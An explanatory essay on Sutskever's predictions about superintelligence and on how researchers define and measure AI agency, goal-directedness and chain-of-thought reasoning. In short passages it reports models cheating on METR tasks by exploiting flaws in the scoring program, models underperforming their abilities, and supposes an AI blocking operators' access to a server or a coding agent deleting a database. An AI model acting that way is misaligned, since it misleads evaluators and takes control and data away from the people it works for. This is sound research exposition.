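# Agency, reasoning and understanding in future AI systems: what each means, how they might combine, and what follows for safety

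## The prediction and the terms it uses

Researchers use agency, reasoning and understanding to compare current artificial intelligence (AI) systems with those they expect in the future. A system has agency to the degree that it pursues goals by acting on its surroundings with little step-by-step direction. It reasons when it reaches an answer or a choice through intermediate steps that build on earlier ones. It understands something when it grasps how the thing works well enough to handle new cases. Researchers disagree about how much of each property current systems have and whether the three must occur together. These questions matter for safety because a system that understands a great deal but pursues no goals poses different problems from one that has all three properties.

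Ilya Sutskever predicted that future AI systems would combine agency, reasoning and understanding at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver on 13 December 2024. He had been chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and had co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, that June. He said the field was heading for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work. He said such systems would be agents in a real way, would reason, would understand things from limited data without getting confused, and would be aware of themselves. He also said their reasoning would make them hard to predict.

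### The talk

Sutskever was in Vancouver to accept a NeurIPS Test of Time award, which goes to papers from ten years earlier that have shaped research since. NeurIPS made an exception in 2024 by honouring two papers (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*), including *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which Sutskever wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The fullest text of his speech is a transcript on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*. It contains automatic transcription errors, but its main quotations match those in the Reuters report, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*.

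Most of the talk was a retrospective. Sutskever summarized the 2014 recipe as a large neural network that learned from a large data set to predict text one piece at a time. On an old slide, he had claimed that a network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He reasoned that artificial neurons are roughly like biological ones and that biological neurons are slow, so whatever a brain does that quickly cannot need many steps in sequence. His later contrast between intuition and reasoning also comes from this argument. He said deep learning had so far copied the fast, intuitive part of human thought.

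### Pre-training, and whether it is ending

The recipe led to the modern language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first and largest training stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly changes the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens. To write something new, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

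Developers measure progress in pre-training by log-perplexity, also called the loss. For a text of N tokens that the model did not see in training, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

and a lower value means better prediction. On a set of the company's own code, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist from November 2026, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 40%. That sounds like very little. Yet GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning. The essay stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers therefore face one kind of unpredictability that has nothing to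 do with a system reasoning its way to a surprising move: they do not know in advance what the next model will be able to do.

Sutskever said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data do not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel, a stock that somehow came into being and that the field now uses. He added that the existing stock would still take AI quite far.

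OpenAI's figures partly support this claim. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same data as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. Sutskever spoke during the slower period, and his remark fitted OpenAI's results for a year or so. If he meant that the gains would stop, the faster fall in 2026 is evidence against his claim.

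The acceleration does not contradict his narrower point that the supply of human text is finite. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, but not to a new source of text. The words "as we know it" also allow for pre-training to continue by a different method. And the figures come from one company's models on one company's code, which is limited evidence about the whole field. The longer-term prediction does not depend much on this one, because if systems with the three properties can be built at all, a better form of pre-training might be part of how they are built.

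### Reinforcement learning, chains of thought and tools

Sutskever named three things people were trying in order to get past the limit: agents, synthetic data, and more computation at the time of use. He presented them as other people's speculations and was openly vague about the first two. Synthetic data are training material that AI systems produce, and he said that working out what this should mean was a big challenge. He himself offered an analogy from biology. On a plot of brain size against body size, most mammals lie along one line, but the close relatives of modern humans lie along a line with a different slope. He took this as a precedent for finding a second way to scale, though it gives no reason to prefer any of the three approaches.

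The third candidate was the most concrete, because OpenAI had already released o1, a model that uses extra computation on a problem before it answers. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. A model that has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately must fit the whole calculation within that limit. If it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, it then only has to add the two numbers it has written. This written working is called a chain of thought. Software can also use the extra computation by having the model produce several answers and choosing among them, which is the version Reuters described.

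A chain of thought could already improve GPT-4's answers. Developers made later models much better at using one through reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a system's attempts and makes those that score well more likely. Sutskever described the procedure in November 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes perhaps thousands, or perhaps hundreds of thousands, of actions or "thoughts" to produce a solution, which a grader then scores. That one score is the training signal for every step. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt, so long tasks use a lot of computation for little learning. One remedy he favours is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. If the model concludes after a thousand steps that an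 approach is hopeless, training can use that estimate to make the model less likely to choose the approach again, without waiting for a final answer.

In pre-training, developers want all the text they can get, but in reinforcement learning they must choose the tasks and how to score them. Sutskever suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, choose tasks that resemble the public tests they want to look good on.

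A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent, in the loose sense engineers use, when other software lets it call tools in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a description of the tools, such as a web search, a file editor and a command line. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit. A person who asks such a system to repair a program specifies only the result, and the system may take dozens of steps to reach it, such as opening files, running tests, reading an error message, changing a line and testing again.

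### What Sutskever claimed about superintelligence

In December 2024 systems of this kind existed but worked poorly. Sutskever first said they were not agents in any meaningful sense, then decided that was too strong and called them "very very slightly agentic". They also scored far above people on some tests yet got confused in ordinary use, and he did not know how to reconcile the two.

He then said that all of that would change sooner or later. According to *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he stated explicitly that he was not saying how or when. He gave a substantial argument only for the claim about reasoning, which was that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players. He said briefly that self-awareness is useful and that we are part of our own models of the world. He gave no argument for real agency or for understanding from limited data, and said only that present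 systems are severely limited in both and that these limitations would go away. A listener could accept this because of his good record, but should notice that they are relying on that record rather than on an argument.

"Unpredictable" also needs more care than the talk gave it. After the talk, somebody asked whether a model that reasons would be able to notice and correct its own hallucinations, the false statements that language models make confidently. Sutskever thought this highly plausible and said it might already be happening. His view therefore implies that reasoning would make a system's answers more reliable while making its behaviour harder to predict. Both can be true only if an observer can be confident that an answer will be right without knowing in advance what it will be or how the system will reach it.

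He did not say what problems such systems would cause. He left that to the audience as an exercise.

### The restatement of 2025

Eleven months later, in the interview with Patel, Sutskever had shifted his emphasis to learning. He now thought that the usual term for the goal, artificial general intelligence, had misled people. The term arose in reaction to "narrow" programs that could only play chess, and pre-training seemed to fit it because it improves a model at nearly everything at once. The term and the method together led people to imagine a finished system that already knows how to do every job. A human being would not meet that standard, he said, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and keep learning.

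Sutskever therefore pictured superintelligence as a very able 15-year-old who is eager to start but doesn't know much, and who goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, not one that already can, and Sutskever agreed. Once released, such a system would go through a period of trial and error in the world, and what it could eventually do would depend on where it had worked.

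In 2024, understanding from limited data was one item in Sutskever's list. By November 2025 it was central to his prediction, along with the complaint that present models generalise much worse than people do. He had become less certain about agency. He wondered whether the answer to the dangers of very powerful systems might be not to build a reinforcement-learning agent "in the usual sense", and he allowed that a superintelligence could be narrow and still useful. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and as a result goes on to surpass people, was "5 to 20" years off, or between about 2030 and 2045. He expected current methods to make some further progress and then stall.

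Sutskever expected competition to produce many companies, each with an AI that had become superb in its own specialty, just as competition produces specialists in markets and in evolution. Patel questioned this, because the first company to have a human-like learner could set a copy to learn each job in the economy. Sutskever called that a valid argument but relied on a strong intuition that things would go differently.

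That exchange is typical of how he forecasts, and others have found the habit frustrating. *An observation on self-play* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, remarked that the NeurIPS talk "shed little light on his current work". A more serious complaint is that a prediction with no method and no date can't be tested. The range of 5 to 20 years is an improvement, though it is wide. He still chooses not to describe a method. He told Patel that he had many opinions about how to make machines learn as people do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

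A model from Safe Superintelligence would be more informative than any interview, but so far there does not seem to be one. The company has raised between $7 billion and $8 billion, depending on the report. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a claim by Gavin Baker, one of the company's investors, that its first language model would appear within days. Citing unnamed experts, the article added that the model's weights would change as it read, so it would keep learning after training. This matches what Sutskever had described to Patel, but anyone who had heard the interview could have guessed this, and Sutskever did not comment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that took the rumour into account, summed up the firm's output as "No model, no product, no paper" and gave an 8% chance that it would release or announce anything in 2026.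 In October 2026, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* described the company's funding and aim but named no product. There appear to have been no reports of a release by early December.

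## What it means for an AI system to be an agent

When Sutskever called the systems of 2024 "very very slightly agentic", he assumed that agency comes in degrees, but he did not say what makes one system more agentic than another. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several answers, which disagree even about simple systems. A thermostat turns on a heater when a room gets too cold. A chatbot without tools replies to what people type. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work on software. Almost everyone would call the coding agent the most agentic of the three, but for different reasons, and some definitions in use do not clearly make it an agent.

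### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The most influential answer is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do. When we take the intentional stance, we suppose that it has certain beliefs and goals, and work out what would be sensible for it to do. Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour, even if nothing inside the system looks like a human desire.

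We gain almost nothing by supposing that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, because we can predict its behaviour just as well from a one-line description of the switch. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), denies on similar grounds that a pocket calculator has goals. He accepts that a chess program has them, because ascribing to it the goal of capturing the queen sometimes makes its play easier to understand.

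A coding agent is like the chess program in this respect. An observer who knows that it has to make a set of tests pass can expect it to try a second repair if the first one fails, even if the observer can't guess which commands it will type. The chatbot's goal is less clear. Dung thinks that accurate text prediction is the best goal to ascribe to a sufficiently complex language model. That seems right for a model that has only been pre-trained, but developers train chatbots further to follow instructions, and assuming that a chatbot is trying to give a helpful answer probably predicts its behavior better.

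A weakness of the intentional stance is that it relies only on what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves just as it would if its goal were to stop the water, but nobody thinks it is an agent.

### Whether a system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does, or how likely it is to do it, given what it observes. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

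Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to heading left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. If the mouse keeps heading right in every version, it isn't trying to get the cheese.

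Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenter changes the rules that govern each part of a system's surroundings, one at a time, and records which other rules change in response. An algorithm then uses these responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and in general will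 not adapt. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

This is harder to judge for language models, because their weights are frozen too but they can be given new information. Suppose a coding agent reads that a delete command now only moves files to an archive. It may well start using the command more freely. One could say that its policy changed, since it now acts differently in the same task. One could also say that its policy was always a fixed rule that maps everything the model has read to its next action, and that only the reading changed. But the mouse's brain might also be described as a fixed rule, one that maps its whole history to its next step. Whether a policy has changed therefore depends on where the experimenter draws the line between the policy and its inputs. The same is true of a chatbot, with the added difficulty that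 its "actions" affect little except the conversation.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a closely related criticism. Kenton's procedure requires someone to label some variables as "mechanisms" beforehand. If essentially the same mouse is drawn with and without those labels, the procedure finds an agent in one drawing but not the other.

### Lists of characteristics

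Other researchers have given up on a yes-or-no definition. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics and say that a system is more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can accomplish a goal without being told how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between;
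- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

A literature review is one example. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would find and read the papers itself. The user would no longer specify which ones were relevant, and might not be able to.

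A thermostat acts very directly and is somewhat goal-directed, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote out in full, and it doesn't plan. Chan and colleagues treat factory robots similarly, as highly autonomous but not agents. A chatbot can handle an underspecified request, but a person has to act on the answer. The coding agent has all four characteristics to some degree, and the list fits this kind of system best.

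Dung builds on this list and uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Most have a minimal and a more demanding level. A bacterium is minimally goal-directed because it reliably avoids harmful substances. The higher level requires a system to represent possible outcomes and their value, and to choose the action with the best expected result. Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons, which he suggests may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them. Some goal-directedness is necessary for any of the other dimensions. A robot that moved at random might act without anyone's help, but he would not call it an agent.

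Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, characterize AI agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so changing a simulated environment counts for less than changing a physical one. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing multiple goals that the system breaks into many subgoals. Generality is the range of tasks the system can perform. They rated DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, two language models and Waymo's self-driving car.

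| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four systems are old now, and a coding agent of 2026 would presumably score above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several dimensions, but the ratings still show how profiles can be used to compare systems. Dung proposes that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is more of an agent than ChatGPT-3.5. The rule can't rank Claude against the Waymo car, because the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. People who argue about which of two systems is "more agentic" are often comparing systems that can't be ranked this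 way, without realising it.

The two accounts also disagree about the chatbot. Dung gives a language model without tools no autonomy, since it does nothing until prompted, and no efficacy, since it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 on both. The accounts differ partly because Dung's definition of autonomy includes starting to act unprompted, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word to mean acting without direction once a task has begun. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count changes in what users think and decide as an effect on the world, which Dung doesn't.

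Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale gives a 3 to a system with a small effect on a physical environment, so a thermostat would seem to score the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They do say that the scale is a rough heuristic and needs refinement for particular sectors.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Everyone on this list includes goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues have tried to quantify it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from an idea of Dennett's. It treats a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming the system pursues that goal predicts its behaviour better than chance does.

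Suppose a system chooses between an option that serves the goal, with a utility of 1, and one that doesn't, with a utility of 0. Let p be the probability that the system picks the option that serves the goal.

The method compares the system with a family of imaginary agents that pursue the goal with every possible level of competence. For each average utility that is attainable, the family contains the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The randomness keeps the comparison fair, because any other regularity in the imaginary agent would be an assumption about the system with nothing to support it. With two options there is one such agent for each probability q of picking the goal-serving option, and one can write it as

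q = e^β / (e^β + 1)

where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, at β = 2.2 it picks the goal-serving option about 90% of the time, and as β grows without limit it always does.

The next step is to score how well each imaginary agent predicts the real system. A prediction that gave probability q to what actually happened earns log q, the same quantity that developers average to get the loss of a language model. The agent's average score, in bits, is p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). A coin toss would earn log₂ ½ = −1, so the improvement over chance is

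p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1

Goal-directedness is the largest value of this expression for any agent in the family. Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and so q = p. The best predictor is the imaginary agent that is exactly as competent as the real system. Substituting p for q gives

goal-directedness = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the system picks the goal-serving option 50% of the time, both logarithms are −1 and the score is 0. At 90%, the two terms are 0.9 × (−0.152) and 0.1 × (−3.322), which add up to −0.469, so the score is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. At 100%, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

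This agrees with MacDermott and colleagues' general definition, which adds up the same improvement over every decision the system makes. They use natural logarithms, so 1 bit equals 0.69 of their units. In their worked example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, which matches the 0.278 bits that the formula above gives for 80%.

A mouse that always turns right scores 0 if the cheese is equally often on either side. An observer can predict its every move, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants the cheese would help the observer no more than tossing a coin. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53, the same as one that approaches it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese that often is as unlikely to be an accident as approaching it that often. They mention that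 one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

The maximum score also grows with the size of the problem. One choice among four options can yield up to 2 bits, and ten choices between two options can yield up to 10. The score is best read as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal, and a longer task can provide more evidence. Comparing a chess program's score with a thermostat's therefore doesn't show which one pursues its goal more strongly.

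When the goal is unknown, the method searches over many possible utility functions and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method with and without a stated goal in a small grid world with a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured an optimal policy for each size. Its score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal when many policies would succeed. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy always went for the nearest goal squares, so the search could fit a narrower goal than the stated one.

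### What the measure misses

The measure depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to include. If a system is working towards an outcome the researcher left out, it can get a low score and look harmless. It is just as easy to score a system too high, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing precisely those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. For a coding agent, the researcher would have to choose outcomes such as whether the tests pass or whether the agent still has access to the server.

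The score also applies only to the situations where the researcher measured it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. A system might also pursue a goal only because, in those situations, that goal is correlated with the system's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two goals by changing the environment and measuring again, as Kenton and colleagues do, but they leave this to future work.

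The method also has practical limits. It requires running various policies in the environment, and the calculation may be infeasible when the environment is large, as with a company's code base rather than a ten-by-four grid.

### Whether the goal is only in the observer's eye

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well the researcher's chosen model fits the system.

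In one of their weaker counter-examples, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as anything else. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot affect. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest available score in that case, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This reading seems strained, because a score of 0 more naturally means that there is no evidence of goal-directedness.

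Their point about granularity is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it might not want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Any description of a goal can be made slightly more detailed and still fit the same behaviour, and the formula gives us no way to choose between the versions. They also show that the mathematics becomes unmanageable with two mice, each of which has to guess what the other will do. This limitation matters because agents will often have to deal with people and other agents.

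Another way to identify a system's goal might be to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this idea by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it, but it may show only that raw weights are a poor place to look. The result is also weak evidence about agents, because the networks sorted data points and did not pursue anything in an environment.

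The best reply to the general objection is that once a researcher has chosen the outcomes and the range of situations, the result does not depend on the observer. The 90% system scores 0.53 whoever does the calculation. Dung similarly says that minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour, which Dennett's stance allows one to pick out. Granularity matters less in practice because an investigator usually has a particular question in mind. Someone who worries that a model will block its operators' access to a server needs to know whether it will keep blocking them when they try another route, not whether it "really" wants to keep running or to finish its task.

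Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They are willing to treat the measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But they would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and record how persistent or sensitive to norms they are, without deciding beforehand what the agents' goals are.

### Ability without effort

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't really trying, and success rates do not distinguish the two. In *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tested for this difference by measuring a model's abilities on small subtasks, working out how well a system with those abilities could do on a larger task, and comparing this with how well the model actually did.

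Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. It has shown on subtasks that it can take repeated measurements, average them and stack blocks in a given order. If it then measures each block only once, picks the wrong ones and builds a short tower, it failed because it did not use skills it had towards the goal. A weak model that uses all its abilities would therefore count as more goal-directed than a strong model that does not.

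Everitt and colleagues applied this to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, on tasks that required information gathering, cognitive effort and carrying out a plan. Most models performed below what their abilities allowed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Prompts that urged the model to try harder had only a moderate effect. If these findings are right, developers can make a system more agentic without making it more skilled, by getting it to use more of the ability it already has.

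The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since used a great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks, which ought to reward persistence, so the figures may well be out of date. The method is still current, but it covers only goals that somebody has given the model and cannot detect unrequested goals that the model picked up in training.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure in discussions of agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using a measure of this type as a proxy for goal complexity, because longer tasks tend to involve more steps.

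To compute it, METR assembles a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where it has no measurement. It then has the model attempt every task, usually several times, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. If h is one hour and k is 0.69, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be trusted with an hour's work. The horizon is also measured in human time, and the model itself may take only minutes.

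METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected the model behind these estimates, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours".

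METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks on which the model often fails. Once a model completes most of even the longest tasks, that length lies at or beyond the edge of the data. The estimate then depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the fitted curve, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can move it by many hours. This set of tasks can therefore no longer show whether models are improving as fast as before, or faster.

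METR's June 2026 horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR treated cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The estimate is lower if METR counts such runs as failures and higher if it counts them as successes. If METR excludes them, it loses data on long tasks, where it has the least. METR described its June figures as not robust.

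None of these choices is simply correct, because each measures something different. An employer who wants the work done should count a cheating run as a failure. But finding and exploiting the flaw may take considerable planning, and by almost any of the definitions above, a system that does so is acting as an agent, though with a different goal from the one its users intended. A time horizon measures how far a system can carry out other people's goals, so it can fall when the system gets better at pursuing a different goal.

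### Whether agency can increase at all

Figures like METR's encourage people to say that AI is becoming more agentic. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), a paper from the AI ethics conference AIES, Timaite and Castelle consider this way of talking nonsensical. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology, where many scholars hold that agency is something people attribute to one another rather than a quantity an individual contains.

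Timaite and Castelle describe agency as having two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control and design one's behaviour and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame an agent, recognise its right to do certain things, and hold it to its obligations. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s and found that five left out accountability. They criticise Chan and colleagues for a notion of "increasing agency" that mixes observable and unobservable properties and never defines agency directly. As a test, they ask whether you would blame an AI agent for its mistakes, or give it a gift and expect something in return. If the idea is absurd, they think the system is not an agent in any full sense.

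They also suspect that companies want the public to believe their products act by themselves because this makes it easier to blame the product when it does damage. They borrow the term "agency washing" for this.

Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that makers and regulators should be responsible for what their systems do, and point out that calling a system an agent doesn't remove that responsibility. The law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, without denying that the employee acted. They add that if we rule out agency in machines from the start, we will not notice when we are handing our own agency over to them.

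Agency can come in degrees in the deliberately narrow sense that Chan and colleagues use. How much a user has to specify and how often a person has to approve an action are both observable, and both can increase or decrease. This could be called "delegation" instead without losing any meaning. A coding agent that deletes a customer database destroys the same data whether or not anyone regards it as answerable.

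Timaite and Castelle are right, though, that agency in this narrow sense does not belong to a model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and where it is deployed. A company that gives a chatbot a command line and stops checking its actions has made a more agentic system without changing the model's weights, and it is hard to see how the company could then blame the model for becoming an agent. No definition of agency will settle who should pay for the damage. Timaite and Castelle would leave that question to licensing, and they cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate.

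## What it means for an AI system to reason

Sutskever predicted that superintelligent systems would reason, and said that early signs of this were already visible. He presumably had in mind models like o1, which write out their working before they answer. People disagree about whether such models reason, partly because they use the word "reason" in at least four senses.

### Four senses of reasoning

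In logic, to reason is to draw valid inferences, meaning inferences whose conclusions must be true if their premises are. A mathematical proof meets this standard if every line follows from earlier ones, regardless of who wrote it or how long it took.

Computer scientists often use "reasoning" to mean multi-step computation, in which each step uses the result of an earlier one, as in long division. This definition is probably too broad on its own, because a pocket calculator also computes in this way and few people would say that it reasons.

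Reasoning can also mean search. A chess program considers possible moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and looks further ahead along the promising lines. Its estimates may be wrong, so a search can be very useful without being logically valid.

Psychologists contrast slow deliberation with fast intuition. Sutskever drew this contrast in the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, where he called what a brain does in a tenth of a second a "gut feeling". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his ten-layer argument, probably fairly, as simplistic because it equates artificial neurons with biological ones. But a network that answers immediately is also limited for a mathematical reason that assumes nothing about brains.

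### How a chain of thought adds computing power

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text, partly by combining it with the lists for earlier tokens. The network can process all the tokens of a question at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one below it. A longer question therefore adds computation within each layer but doesn't add sequential steps. A network with 100 layers computes its next token in 100 sequential steps, whether the question is easy or hard.

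Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a thousand swaps of the cups. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through the list one swap at a time, which takes a thousand steps. A network could instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

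If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each written token becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can start from that position. A thousand written tokens give the 100-layer network 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this adds. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of intermediate tokens that the transformer may write before it answers. Their main result is

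TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(t + log n) is the set it can solve with about t + log n units of memory, where n is the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If t is a fixed power of n, both time bounds grow no faster than a power of n. Transformers can then solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n.

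| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. It cannot follow the five cups through lists of every length. |
| About log n | At most the problems that need very little memory. It still cannot decide whether one place is reachable from another along one-way streets. |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups. |
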